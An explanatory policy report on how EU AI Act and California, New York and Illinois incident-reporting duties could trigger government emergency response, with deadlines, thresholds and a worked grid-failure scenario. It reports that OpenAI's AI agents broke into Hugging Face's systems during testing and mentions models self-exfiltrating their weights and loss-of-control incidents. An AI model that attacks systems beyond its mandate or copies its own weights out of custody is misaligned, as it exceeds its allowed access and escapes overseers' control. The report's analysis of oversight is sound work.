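# Serious AI incident reports as triggers for government action: EU and US state law

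## What an incident report is for, and what a government trigger needs

In August 2026, an official of California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) told state legislators that a hack of another company by OpenAI's AI agents "did not meet the threshold" for a report to the state, according to Mission Local. An AI agent is a system that uses software tools to pursue a goal over many steps with little human direction. SB 53, a 2025 California law, sets the threshold, and Cal OES would have received the report.

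California's SB 53 is one of a few laws that require AI companies to report certain incidents to a public authority within a set time. The European Union's AI Act includes such duties, and New York and Illinois have since passed laws similar to California's. Governments also need a way to tell when an AI incident requires an emergency response rather than routine supervision. A mandatory report seems like a natural signal because it is official, has a deadline, and usually comes from the company closest to the event. Whether it could serve that purpose depends a good deal on why legislators required the reports.

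### Why the law makes companies report

The company that builds a model is normally the first to know when something goes wrong with it, because its staff run the tests and hold the logs. It may also have good commercial reasons not to disclose the problem. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes a major gap between what companies and governments understand about the technology, and presents compulsory reporting as a way to narrow it. The gap is widest for models that a company uses internally and has not released, since outsiders cannot study them.

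The company does not always know first, though. Hugging Face, the platform that OpenAI's agents broke into, detected the intrusion and shut it down days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing, according to KQED. Automated monitoring also misses many incidents. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Yan and colleagues on generative AI cloud services, where people rather than automated monitors had reported 38.3% of the incidents. California's law makes some allowance for this by providing a reporting channel for the public as well as developers, according to the bill summary that Sidley reproduces. But outsiders can report only what they can observe. Hugging Face could see that an autonomous agent had attacked it, but the public learned whose agent it was when OpenAI disclosed it.

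Sidhu and colleagues found no consensus on the role of incident reports. A report might give enough detail for someone to work out the cause, only flag a case that deserves investigation, or serve as one data point in a search for patterns. Each of these uses favours a different kind of law.

The best-established purpose of incident reporting is *learning*. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written at the request of Governor Gavin Newsom, treats "adverse event reporting" as a way to pool information from many incidents, so that regulators can warn users and write better rules later. Its precedents come from medicine and aviation, and include the confidential reporting system for aviation safety incidents that NASA runs on behalf of the US aviation regulator. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) places SB 53 in this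 tradition and describes its aim as generating evidence about AI risks to inform future policy. A system built for learning needs many reports, including reports of near misses, which are events that show a dangerous failure but cause little or no harm. It can wait for these reports, because a full account after two months is more useful for learning than a partial one on the first day.

*Enforcement* uses the report as evidence. A filed report records what the company knew on a given date, and a regulator or court can compare that with what the company did next. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, calling it "entirely foreseeable" given the company's security practices (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). The suit followed an investigation that the attorney general opened after the attack, even though Cal OES had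 taken the view that SB 53 required no report. So enforcement can proceed without these reports, but it needs preserved evidence. *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026) notes that the state laws require companies to report incidents without specifying what investigation follows or what evidence the companies must keep.

Enforcement can also make it harder to learn from incidents, because a company that expects a lawsuit has a strong incentive to report as little as the law allows. American aviation authorities address this by offering limited immunity from enforcement to people who voluntarily report safety problems.

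*Emergency warning* is the purpose that matters most for escalation. It lets a government act before harm starts or while it is still unfolding. Speed matters more than completeness, so a rough notice that turns out to be partly wrong is acceptable. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) shows how far this is from a learning system. It proposes moving from a passive database of incidents to declared phases of incident activity, which requires reports in real time or close to it. Arnold and Llerena expect that only a small subset of the most severe incidents will need a rapid response from law enforcement and others, and they would accept slower reporting for many of the rest, including the Hugging Face breach.

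Legislators have mixed these purposes. A California Assembly committee analysis describes SB 53's reporting mechanism as a way to ensure that severe events are "tracked and addressed in a timely manner." Tracking events is a form of learning, but addressing them in a timely manner is closer to warning and is a much harder promise to keep.

### The threshold for reporting and the threshold for activation

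An escalation trigger is a defined event that moves a government from routine supervision to a higher level of response. Several agencies might start meeting daily, a state might ask for federal help, or, in the extreme case, a governor might declare an emergency. Agreeing on the event and the response in advance keeps officials from losing time early in a crisis debating whether to escalate.

In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) built a scheme of this kind for international use and tried it on ten incidents, some real and some constructed variants. The scheme sorts each incident into "escalate" (countries need to coordinate), "alert" (they should share information or offer support) or "discard" (no international response needed). Five incidents came out as escalate, two as alert and three as discard, although all ten were serious enough to be worth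 studying. The exercise also showed that even a well-drafted trigger will never fire unless somebody holds data in which the event is visible and there are workable definitions of the event.

A government therefore needs two separate thresholds. The *reporting threshold* is the point at which a company must tell the authority that something has happened. The *activation threshold* is the point at which the government begins an emergency response. The reporting threshold should normally be much lower, because a report takes a company some hours of work, while an emergency response pulls staff off other jobs, alarms the public and may interrupt a service that people depend on. Officials also need the contents of the report to judge whether to activate a response. Arnold and Llerena make this point against the state laws, whose conditions a company may be unable to assess without considerable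 investigation. They argue that reporting is meant to produce that information, so it makes little sense to require it beforehand.

Public health has long separated reporting an event from declaring an emergency. Gomez and colleagues point out that under the World Health Organization's International Health Regulations, a country must report even a single case of smallpox. The organisation's Director-General decides separately whether to declare an emergency. The threshold for reporting is very low and the threshold for declaring an emergency is high, but it is clear who decides whether to move from one to the other.

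In AI law, the threshold for reporting an incident is sometimes as high as the threshold for government action. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from listed causes. Actual harm from such a risk is one of the four kinds of event that a company must report. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) notes that its own definition of an AI catastrophe is consistent with both SB 53's figures and the most severe tier of China's national plan for natural disaster relief. For that kind of event, then, the duty to report begins at roughly the scale of disaster for which a national government would reserve its highest level of response, and by then the government would hardly need the report. This flaw comes from using a definition of catastrophe as a reporting threshold, and it affects only part of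 the law, because the other kinds of reportable event have lower thresholds.

At the upper end, by contrast, activation thresholds mostly do not exist. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no clear thresholds for when a failure of human oversight to constrain an autonomous AI should set off an emergency response. In *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance*, a humanitarian-response worker asks who decides that an AI incident has become an international emergency.

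An emergency plan could name the arrival of a certain kind of incident report as the event that starts a higher level of response. The four reporting laws could supply that trigger, although no legislature wrote them for this purpose. Their usefulness would then depend on whether the right incidents produce reports and whether those reports reach the people who would respond.

### Six questions for any reporting law

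Bommasani and colleagues say that the designers of a reporting system must specify which events to report, what information to include, who must or may report, and which bodies receive the results. That list is about right for a system meant for learning, but a trigger for government action also needs a deadline and rules on what the recipient may do.

1. **What event counts?** If a law covers only harm that has already happened, the report arrives too late to prevent it. The definition also has to describe something that an engineer could recognise at the time, without a court's help.
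2. **Whose knowledge starts the clock?** The reporting clock is the time a company has to report, counted from a moment that the law defines. That moment may be awareness of the event, discovery of it, or a determination that it qualifies. An engineer may notice strange network traffic long before the company's lawyers conclude that an incident has occurred, and some clocks do not start until the lawyers are done.
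3. **How long does it run?** The useful comparison is with the speed of the incident itself. A short deadline on a clock that starts late can be worse than a long deadline on one that starts early.
4. **Who receives the report?** This is the receiving authority. In California it is an emergency services office; New York chose a new office inside its financial regulator, and the EU's rules for general-purpose models involve a unit of the European Commission. These bodies differ in expertise, and probably also in whether anyone reads the inbox on a Sunday.
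5. **What can that body order?** An authority that can demand documents, or stop a company from running a model, is in a different position from one that can only read what it receives. The second kind has to persuade somebody else to act.
6. **Whom must it tell?** Arnold and Llerena warn that if reports sit inside a state agency with limited authority, society pays the cost of reporting and gets little of the benefit. A *duty* to pass the report on is worth much more here than permission to do so, because a trigger that depends on an official's initiative is hardly automatic.

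### Which companies and systems the laws cover

An event can count only if the law covers the company or its product, and the EU and the American states define that coverage differently.

The AI Act has two relevant classes. A *high-risk AI system* is one used for a purpose that the Act lists as high-risk. National Law Review gives employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure as examples. So the same underlying model can be part of a high-risk system when it ranks job applicants but not when it suggests recipes. A *general-purpose AI model with systemic risk* is one of the most capable general models, whatever people use it for. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this class if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations.

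Whether the three state laws apply depends on the company. A *frontier developer* is one that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, and a *large* frontier developer also has over $500 million in annual revenue. The duty to report incidents covers every frontier developer, including those below the revenue line, although the California Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), the background paper for the August hearing, describes SB 53 as applying to developers that meet both tests.

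Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into making a model. Ten thousand chips, each running continuously at 10^15 operations a second, would reach 10^25 in under twelve days and 10^26 in about 116. Legislators like compute as a threshold because it is a number that the company knows before releasing the model and before anyone has established what the model can do. But compute is only a proxy for danger, and better training methods get more capability out of the same amount, so a fixed threshold covers less and less of what its drafters were worried about. Bommasani and colleagues call such thresholds "often imperfect but necessary" and recommend that governments keep the means to update the number or replace the metric. When a model from a company below the state threshold causes an incident, nobody has to report it to the state, even if the same incident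 would be reportable for a company above the threshold. And because the state threshold of 10^26 is ten times the EU's 10^25, a general-purpose model can fall within the EU's presumption while its developer has no duty in California.

On 6 December 2026 the laws stand as follows:

- **EU AI Act, general-purpose models:** the duties have applied since August 2025.
- **EU AI Act, high-risk systems:** most of the obligations do not apply yet, because an amending regulation, covered in White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, moved the start for stand-alone systems to 2 December 2027.
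- **California, SB 53:** in force since January 2026, as Fortune (2026) notes.
- **New York, RAISE Act:** the state has enacted it, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).
- **Illinois, SB 315:** the state has enacted it too, with the same definition of a reportable incident as California and New York.

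## The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems: Article 73

Article 73 of the AI Act requires the *provider* of a high-risk AI system, meaning the company that develops it or sells it under its own name, to report any serious incident. The provider reports to the market surveillance authority of the member state where the incident occurred, which is the national body that supervises high-risk systems. Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk have a separate duty. The EU has postponed so much of the surrounding law that Article 73 will have practically no effect before 2 December 2027. It is still relevant here because it sets a deadline for the authority to act on a report, and a trigger for government action needs something like that.

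The law firm DLA Piper (2025) reports broad industry criticism of undefined or vague terms in the definition of a serious incident. The Act required the Commission to issue guidance by 2 August 2025. The Commission announced a draft on 26 September, almost eight weeks late, and invited comments until 7 November (European Commission, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). Another law firm, Latham & Watkins, expected a final version to apply from 2 August 2026, but none had appeared by 6 December 2026. The draft, *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act*, therefore remains the best evidence of how the Commission reads the article, but only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

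The first of several aims the Commission lists for the reporting duty in that draft is an "early warning system", through which authorities could spot harmful patterns or important risks early. This is closer to learning from many reports than to raising an alarm about one, although the Commission also wants authorities to take timely corrective measures.

### The four harms

Under Article 3(49), a serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly leads to" any of the following:

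- (a) a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health;
- (b) a "serious and irreversible disruption" in the management or operation of critical infrastructure;
- (c) a breach of obligations in EU law that protect fundamental rights;
- (d) serious harm to property or the environment.

All four are harms that have already happened. The OECD, whose definitions the Commission tries to follow, calls an event that could have caused harm an "AI hazard", and Article 73 does not require providers to report hazards. If an AI controller sends dangerous commands to a water plant and an engineer blocks them in time, the provider does not have to report it.

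The words "directly or indirectly" broaden the definition. Under the European Commission's proposed test, a malfunction is a cause if the harm would not have occurred without it, or probably would not have. This includes harm that follows from a human decision, such as a patient's injury when a system misreads a medical scan and a physician relies on it to choose the wrong treatment. The Commission would exclude harm that results from users operating the system in a wrong and unexpected way, but include harm from misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee. A provider could therefore dispute whether misuse was foreseeable while the reporting deadline approaches.

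For infrastructure, the draft sets a low bar for "serious". A disruption qualifies if it might threaten lives, if it destroys key infrastructure, or if it causes "disruption in social and economic activities", which would take in almost any sizeable blackout. "Irreversible" does the filtering. The Commission's examples include:

- damage that requires rebuilding physical infrastructure, or that destroys specialised equipment which is not readily available;
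- contamination of water, soil or air;
- the loss of patient records or financial transactions that nobody can reliably reconstruct;
- a power substation or rail junction out of action for good, with a replacement years away.

A one-day regional blackout is serious but, on this reading, not irreversible, so it would be reportable only through side effects such as an injury. This makes (b) a poor escalation trigger, because the time to respond to a blackout is while the power is off, when nobody can yet say what will be permanent. The Commission partly fixes this problem by telling a provider who is still unsure on the second day to send an initial report anyway, but that instruction exists only in the draft.

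The threshold is much lower for harm to people and property. A condition that puts someone in hospital, or keeps them there longer, is serious harm to health, so a single hospital stay is reportable even though a day-long power cut across a region is not reportable in itself. Damage to property is serious if the owner can no longer use the property for its purpose, and the Commission suggests a minimum of 5% of the purchase price.

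Point (c), which covers fundamental rights, lacks the word "serious", so on its face it applies to every breach, however small. The European Commission reads it narrowly and would require reports only of infringements that significantly interfere with rights on a large scale, because otherwise authorities would receive many reports that call for no action. Its example is a recruitment system that excludes candidates by ethnicity or gender. The draft is not quite consistent, because another of its examples is hardly large-scale. To illustrate indirect causation, it describes a single person who loses a loan because a credit-scoring system wrongly flagged them.

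### When the clocks start

The Future of Life Institute's *Article 73*, an annotated copy of the article from a nonprofit that works on AI risk, shows three time limits:

- 15 days in general;
- 10 days if a person has died;
- 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or for a "widespread infringement".

A widespread infringement is an unlawful act that harms the collective interests of people in several member states, such as public health or working democratic institutions. Either the act reaches at least two member states beyond the one where it began, or the same operator commits it in at least three at once. The Commission adds that the two-day limit applies only if the event is also a serious incident.

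These deadlines are outer limits, and the basic duty is to report immediately. In the general case, that means as soon as the provider has established a causal link between its system and the incident, or the "reasonable likelihood" of one. After a death, suspecting a link is enough. For infrastructure incidents, the article requires an immediate report and mentions no causal finding. Providers must also take the severity of the incident into account, so a company that waits until day 15 to report a severe incident may already have broken the law.

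The outer limits for reporting start when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of the serious incident. The *deployer* is the organisation that uses the system, such as a hospital or a grid company. This wording creates two ambiguities that the draft guidance does not resolve.

Article 73 leaves unclear what a provider must be aware of before the 15-day reporting limit starts to run. A serious incident is by definition an AI malfunction that has led to harm, so a provider that knows about the harm but has not yet connected it to its software could say that it is not aware of a serious incident and that the 15 days have not begun. Authorities would presumably resist this reading, because the 15-day limit would then add little to the duty to report once a link between the system and the harm is likely. Still, a company that would rather not report has an incentive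 not to investigate the cause thoroughly.

The other ambiguity is whose awareness starts the provider's reporting period. One paragraph of the Commission's draft counts from the awareness of the "provider/deployer", and another from the awareness of the provider alone. A deployer normally sees the harm first, so if its awareness starts the period, the provider may have only hours left to report when it first hears of the problem.

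Article 26 also requires deployers to inform the provider of a serious incident immediately, and then the importer or distributor and the market surveillance authority. The Commission takes "immediately" to mean within 24 hours. A deployer that cannot reach the provider within 24 hours takes over the provider's obligations. In principle, the authority could therefore first learn of an incident from the deployer, a day or more before the provider reports it.

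Article 73 lets a provider send an incomplete initial report and complete it later. This works well for emergency warnings because authorities don't have to wait for a full account. After reporting, the provider must investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action.

During the investigation, the provider may not alter the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes until it has informed the authorities. The European Commission interprets this broadly, listing software updates, new configurations, edits to log files, overwritten training data and disabled monitoring tools among the relevant changes. LaRoche found such a rule missing from the American state laws. The rule could be awkward when a system is still causing harm and the obvious remedy is a patch. But the provider only has to inform the authority, not wait for permission, so a company in a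 hurry to repair its system also has a reason to contact the authority early.

### What the authority must do and can do

Within seven days of receiving the provider's report, the authority must take "appropriate measures" under Article 19 of Regulation 2019/1020, the EU's general law on checking products after they reach the market. According to Latham & Watkins, these may include recall (taking a product back from its users), withdrawal (stopping further supply) or prohibition (barring sales). The same regulation lets authorities take and reverse-engineer samples, impose penalties, and require access to an online service to be restricted if nothing else would eliminate a serious risk.

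The seven days are better understood as a deadline for deciding whether to act than as a requirement to act within a week. Article 19 is headed "Products presenting a serious risk" in Lexaris' *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020* (2019), and an authority needs a risk assessment before it can classify a product that way. Article 73 also requires national authorities to notify the Commission of a serious incident "whether or not they have taken action on it", which implies that they may sometimes take none.

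These are also powers over products, and they work well when people can stop using the product, as with a faulty toaster or a biased recruitment tool. Before an authority recalls software that balances a power grid, it needs to find out within a week what the operator will run in its place.

The duty to notify the Commission is the part of Article 73 that most resembles a trigger. Authorities must notify it immediately of every serious incident. The notice goes through Article 20 of the product regulation, which uses RAPEX, the EU's alert network for dangerous products, as EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2021)346* explains. What happens next is much less clear. The draft guidance covers the Commission's own role in a single line about informing other market authorities. If the incident involves fundamental rights, the authority must also inform the national bodies that protect them. Article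 73 does not require anyone to tell a civil protection agency.

Authorities also share a database, described in the consolidated regulation from EUR-Lex (2024). After an in-depth check of a product, they enter the measures they took, their test reports, the company's corrective action and any readily available reports of injuries. The Commission and authorities in other member states can read the entries. This would help an authority in Spain recognise a fault that its Finnish counterpart had already investigated, though probably with some delay.

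Under the amendments in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), another annotated legal text, a company that builds both a general-purpose model and a high-risk system on top of it will generally report incidents to the Commission's AI Office. The AI Office must then promptly pass the information to the authority in the member state where the provider or its legal representative is situated, which may not be where the harm occurred. For example, if a system from a provider based in Ireland injures people in Poland, the AI Office must inform the Irish authority. Reports on systems for critical infrastructure are an exception and go to the national authorities.

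### Where another law already requires a report

Article 73 requires less reporting from providers that already have equivalent reporting duties under other EU law. For the stand-alone high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, these providers need only report breaches of fundamental rights. Medical devices have a similar rule. In finance, the Commission applies the exemption to credit scoring and insurance pricing by companies that report under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act.

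The exemption could remove nearly all incident reporting under Article 73 for critical infrastructure, because two directives already require operators to report incidents. The Critical Entities Resilience Directive (CER) requires them to report within 24 hours any incident that significantly disrupts an essential service or could do so. NIS2, the EU's main cybersecurity directive, requires an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report a month after that. Because both directives cover energy, water, transport and digital infrastructure, the European Commission concludes that only violations of fundamental rights remain reportable under the AI Act for AI systems in these sectors. It gives the example of an AI system that cuts power to low-income areas first because it relies on a proxy for household income.

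On this reading, the two-day limit for critical infrastructure hardly ever applies to the AI systems that run it, and Article 73 would not require a report even for a death.

The legal text seems narrower than that. Article 73(9) exempts systems from *providers* that are subject to equivalent duties, whereas NIS2 and CER mainly bind the companies that operate the infrastructure. A grid company that writes its own control software would be exempt because it is both operator and provider, but an outside software vendor might not be. Elsewhere in the draft, the Commission tells providers to treat an incident as serious under the AI Act when an infrastructure operator has reported it under NIS2, the provider's AI system caused it and the disruption is irreversible. That advice would have little purpose if the provider did not have to report such incidents. The Commission will need to choose between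 these positions in the final guidance.

Losing the AI Act report may not matter much for emergency warning. The older directives require faster reporting, and they cover events capable of causing severe disruption, including near misses that fall outside Article 73. A NIS2 report goes to a national computer security incident response team or another competent authority, which is more useful in an emergency than a product regulator. But nobody has to tell the AI regulators, so if the same model is running in other grids, the people who supervise it may be the last to find out.

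Reporting rules for AI inside regulated products depend on the product. Providers of AI in lifts or toys may have to report the same incident twice, under the AI Act and under the product law. AI in cars and aircraft falls outside Article 73. AI in machinery is moving outside it too, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, a commentary on the amendments, notes that the Commission must write requirements from Article 73 into the machinery rules.

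### What the Digital Omnibus postponed

The Digital Omnibus on AI, the amending regulation that delayed most of the high-risk rules, took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before those rules were due to start. In its preamble, reproduced in EUR-Lex's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the legislators attribute the delay to late technical standards and the late creation of national supervisory bodies. The news site Forkast reports that in June 2026 only nine of the 27 member states had fully designated their authorities under the Act. In many countries, providers might have had trouble finding out where to report an incident.

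Besides the 16-month delay for stand-alone systems, the Omnibus moved the start for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Both delays cover only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III of the Act, so the Omnibus did not postpone Article 73, which is in Chapter IX. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a client briefing, notes that provisions the Omnibus did not postpone began to apply on 2 August 2026. Digital Policy Alert's policy tracker entry *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* accordingly lists incident reporting as in force since that day for high-risk systems in certain regulated products.

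Article 73's reporting duty cannot apply to any system until Section 1 of Chapter III applies, though the tracker's reading is formally defensible. The duty binds providers of high-risk systems, and Article 6, which determines which systems are high-risk, is in Section 1. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) is consistent with this, since it treats Article 6(2) and "the corresponding obligations" as postponed together.

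Article 111(2), which the Omnibus rewrote, supports the same conclusion. If a high-risk system reaches the market before the new start date, the Act applies to its operators only if they significantly change its design after that date. This rule does not cover the Act's prohibitions or certain large EU databases. Every stand-alone system in use today predates the start date for such systems, 2 December 2027. A provider is therefore very unlikely to owe a report under Article 73 before then, although no court has ruled on the point.

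Article 111(2) will limit the reach of Article 73 for much longer than the delay will. A control system that a utility installs in November 2027 can stay outside Article 73 for as long as nobody significantly changes its design. Only systems intended for public authorities have a fixed compliance deadline, 2 August 2030. Infrastructure operators tend to keep equipment for decades, so for years after 2027 much of the AI that runs essential services could fail without anyone having to file an Article 73 report.

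### A regional grid failure in March 2028

Suppose a software vendor sells an AI controller to a regional electricity company in January 2028. The controller selects which lines to load and which customers to disconnect when supply runs short. At noon on Monday 6 March, it miscalculates demand, overloads several lines and blacks out the region.

The vendor has duties under the AI Act only if the controller is high-risk. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a law firm's note, calls this a "narrow gateway" because infrastructure AI qualifies only if it is intended for use as a "safety component". The Omnibus excludes AI that only optimises performance, so the vendor might call its product an efficiency tool. But the Omnibus also covers any system whose failure would endanger health and safety, and a controller that can black out a region should meet that test.

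In this example, the blackout destroys large transformers that will take years to replace, the electricity company tells the vendor on Tuesday, and the vendor is not itself subject to NIS2 or CER. On the narrower reading of the exemption, the dates are as follows.

| Date in 2028 | Day | What happens or falls due |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 6 March | 0 | The controller fails at noon. The electricity company knows at once. |
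| Tuesday 7 March | 1 | By noon the company owes a NIS2 early warning and a CER notification. It must also inform the vendor and the market surveillance authority. |
| Wednesday 8 March | 2 | The vendor's two-day limit expires, if the company's awareness started the clock. |
| Thursday 9 March | 3 | The two-day limit expires, if the vendor's own awareness started it. The vendor sends an incomplete report, and the authority must notify the Commission immediately. The company's 72-hour NIS2 notification is due by noon. |
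| Friday 10 March | 4 | The vendor learns that a patient on a home ventilator died in the blackout. It must report the death as soon as it suspects that its controller was a cause. |
| Thursday 16 March | 10 | The authority's seven days end, counted from the vendor's report. |
| Monday 20 March | 14 | The 10-day limit for reporting the death expires. |
| 9 April | 34 | The company owes its final NIS2 report. |

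If the transformers survive and the power returns after six hours, the two-day limit does not apply, because the disruption was reversible. If the patient had been hospitalized instead of dying, the vendor would have until 25 March, 15 days after it learned of the harm.

On the Commission's wider reading of the exemption, the vendor's deadlines in the table no longer apply. The vendor has to report to the authority only if the controller also violated fundamental rights, for instance by cutting off poorer districts first. If the vendor doesn't report, the authority's seven-day period never starts, because only a provider's report can start it. The electricity company still has to send its NIS2 and CER reports, and arguably its notice under Article 26, since the exemption in Article 73(9) depends on the provider's position.

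The same failure in December 2026 would produce only the reports under NIS2 and CER. The same would be true of a failure in March 2028 if the vendor had put the controller on the market in November 2027 and had not changed its design since.

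## The EU's rules for the most capable general models: Article 55 and the Code of Practice

Most of the high-risk rules do not apply until December 2027, but a shorter duty already applies to companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models. Article 55(1)(c) of the AI Act requires them to track and document serious incidents and report "relevant information" about the incidents and possible corrective measures. They must report to the Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, and "as appropriate" to national authorities. The only deadline is "without undue delay", according to the text reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55*.

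Article 55 sets no reporting period in days, and the Digital Omnibus did not add one. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) treats a reporting duty as unenforceable in practice if any one of four elements is missing, and a reporting period is one of them. That test may be too strict, because a court could still call three months of silence an undue delay. But nobody could say with confidence on the sixth day that a company was late, which matters to an official waiting to start an emergency response.

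The numbers for the Article 55 duty come from the General-Purpose AI *Code of Practice* (2025), a voluntary document that providers can use to demonstrate compliance with the Act. Commitment 9 of its Safety and Security chapter, which is only for providers of models with systemic risk, covers serious incidents. The European Commission expressly left the Article 55 duty out of the draft guidance on Article 73.

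### Four deadlines for a first report

The time for the initial report depends on what the model's involvement led to, directly or indirectly.

| Result | Limit in the Code | Limit in Article 73 |
|---|---|---|
| "Serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| "Serious cybersecurity breach", including cyberattacks and "(self-)exfiltration of model weights" | 5 days | None |
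| A person's death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to physical or mental health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights | 15 days | 15 days, or 2 for a widespread infringement |

These are presumably calendar days, since the Code specifies business days for other documents but not here. Every limit has an exception for "exceptional circumstances", which the Code does not define. Because most serious incidents are exceptional, a company might argue that the incident itself qualifies.

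The five-day limit is the main addition. Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone with a copy can run the model without the developer's safeguards, so the harm from a theft may come months later. The Code's glossary defines exfiltration as "access or transfer" of the weights from secure storage, by an unauthorised person or by the model itself. On its face, this definition covers an intruder who reaches the weights but fails to copy them.

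Until the incident is resolved, the company must send an intermediate report at least every four weeks after the initial one. A final report is due within 60 days after the incident is resolved. An incident counts as resolved once the company has adopted measures to repair the harm, where possible, and to assess and reduce the related systemic risks, so the final deadline depends on how quickly the company acts. Suppose a company learns on 1 March that its model has broken into another firm's servers, and reports this on 6 March. An intermediate report is due by 3 April. If the company resolves the incident on 20 April, the final report is due by 19 June, and the AI Office may have to wait until then for a full analysis of the cause.

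Companies may also cover several similar incidents in the report on the first one, provided they meet the first one's deadlines. This saves paperwork, but it could hide that an incident is spreading, which a government would want to know early.

### What starts the clock, and how hard a company must look

Each period starts when the signatories "become aware of the involvement of their model in the incident". A signatory must report even if it only suspects, "with reasonable likelihood", that its model caused the harm.

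These two phrases are hard to reconcile. It makes more sense to count the days from when the company reasonably suspects the model's involvement than from when it confirms the link. A lawyer could argue for the later date because suspecting a model's involvement is different from being aware of it, but then a suspected incident would be reportable with no deadline, which the drafters can hardly have intended.

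Either way, only the developer's knowledge starts the reporting period. Hugging Face's earlier detection of the July 2026 intrusion would not have started OpenAI's five days. As under Article 73, a slow investigation can postpone the deadline, so the timing of a report depends heavily on how thoroughly the *Code of Practice* requires a company to investigate.

Signatories must review police and media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases. They must make it easier for users, companies that build on the model, and other outsiders to report incidents to them or to the AI Office. They must also "consider" the methods the Code lists for monitoring a model after release. These include user feedback, bug bounties (payments to outsiders who find flaws), monitoring of code repositories and privacy-preserving logs, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview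 of the Code of Practice* (2025).

Most of these methods suit a product that the public uses. They are much less useful for a model in a company's own test environment, where there are no customers to complain and the best evidence is in internal logs. The Code's preamble does say that such evidence may be scattered, lost or overwritten by the time a company becomes aware of an incident, so record-keeping must start beforehand. Companies must keep the documentation for at least five years.

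### What the report contains

On 4 November 2025 the Commission published a template for these reports. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*, its fields follow the information that Commitment 9 requires. The initial report needs seven items:

1. the start and end dates, or the best approximation;
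2. the harm and the people it affected;
3. the chain of events;
4. the model involved;
5. the available evidence of the model's involvement;
6. what the company has done or intends to do;
7. what, if anything, it recommends that the authorities do.

The company may provide two more items later. One is a root cause analysis, covering the model's outputs, the inputs behind them and any safeguards that failed. The other is any related pattern from the company's monitoring, such as data on near misses. If the company does not yet know something, it sends the report anyway and notes in it what is unknown.

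The recommendation to the authorities is the item closest to an alarm. A company could use it to ask the AI Office to warn other developers, or the operators of a certain kind of server. But no item requires the company to say directly whether the incident is still under way, so an official would have to infer that from a missing end date. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, an account by the law firm act legal, remarks that one would expect a field showing whether a report is initial, intermediate or final, which suggests that the template has none. That omission would matter more for warning than for filing, because somebody has to pick out new emergencies from the monthly updates.

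### Who signed, and what binds the rest

When the Commission published its list of signatories in August 2025, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI had signed the whole Code. Elon Musk's xAI had signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which contains the incident deadlines. Meta refused to sign (PPC Land, *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*, 2025), and no Chinese developer was on the list. The chairs who led the drafting of the Safety and Security chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would fall under the systemic-risk rules, so a few absences leave a sizeable gap in the Code's coverage.

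Article 55 also binds companies that did not sign the Code. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on its guidelines for general-purpose models, these companies may comply by "alternative adequate means", but they must argue that those means are adequate, and the Commission then assesses the argument. A company could, for example, adopt a 30-day limit for reporting cyberattacks and argue that it is adequate. The Commission would probably compare that with the Code's five-day limit, but a company that did not sign is not obliged to meet it.

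The five-day deadline is not strictly law for signatories either. A signatory that reports on day eight has broken its commitment under the Code, but it has breached the Act only if the delay was undue. Nor does meeting the deadline guarantee compliance with the Act, since the Code states that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. In practice, a signatory that had promised to report within five days would find it awkward to argue that eight was prompt.

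Providers of models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply with the Act. Developers replace their leading models so often that this later deadline applies to few of the most capable ones, though older models can stay in use for years.

### Breaches without harm, and the words "AI system"

The Code sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents but does not define "serious incident". Its glossary gives the Act's definitions priority over any competing interpretation, so the definition in Article 3(49), which lists four harms, applies. DLA Piper quotes that definition as covering an "incident or malfunctioning of an AI system", but Article 55 regulates models.

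A model is the trained network itself, while a system adds the software, tools and permissions that let the model do things. Taken literally, the definition would never cover a fault in a model, and Article 55(1)(c) would have no effect. In practice, the difference is much smaller. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a legal memorandum for the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, points out that a model can hardly influence the world until somebody integrates it into a system. An agent that breaks into a server is therefore already an AI system, even if the company calls it a research model.

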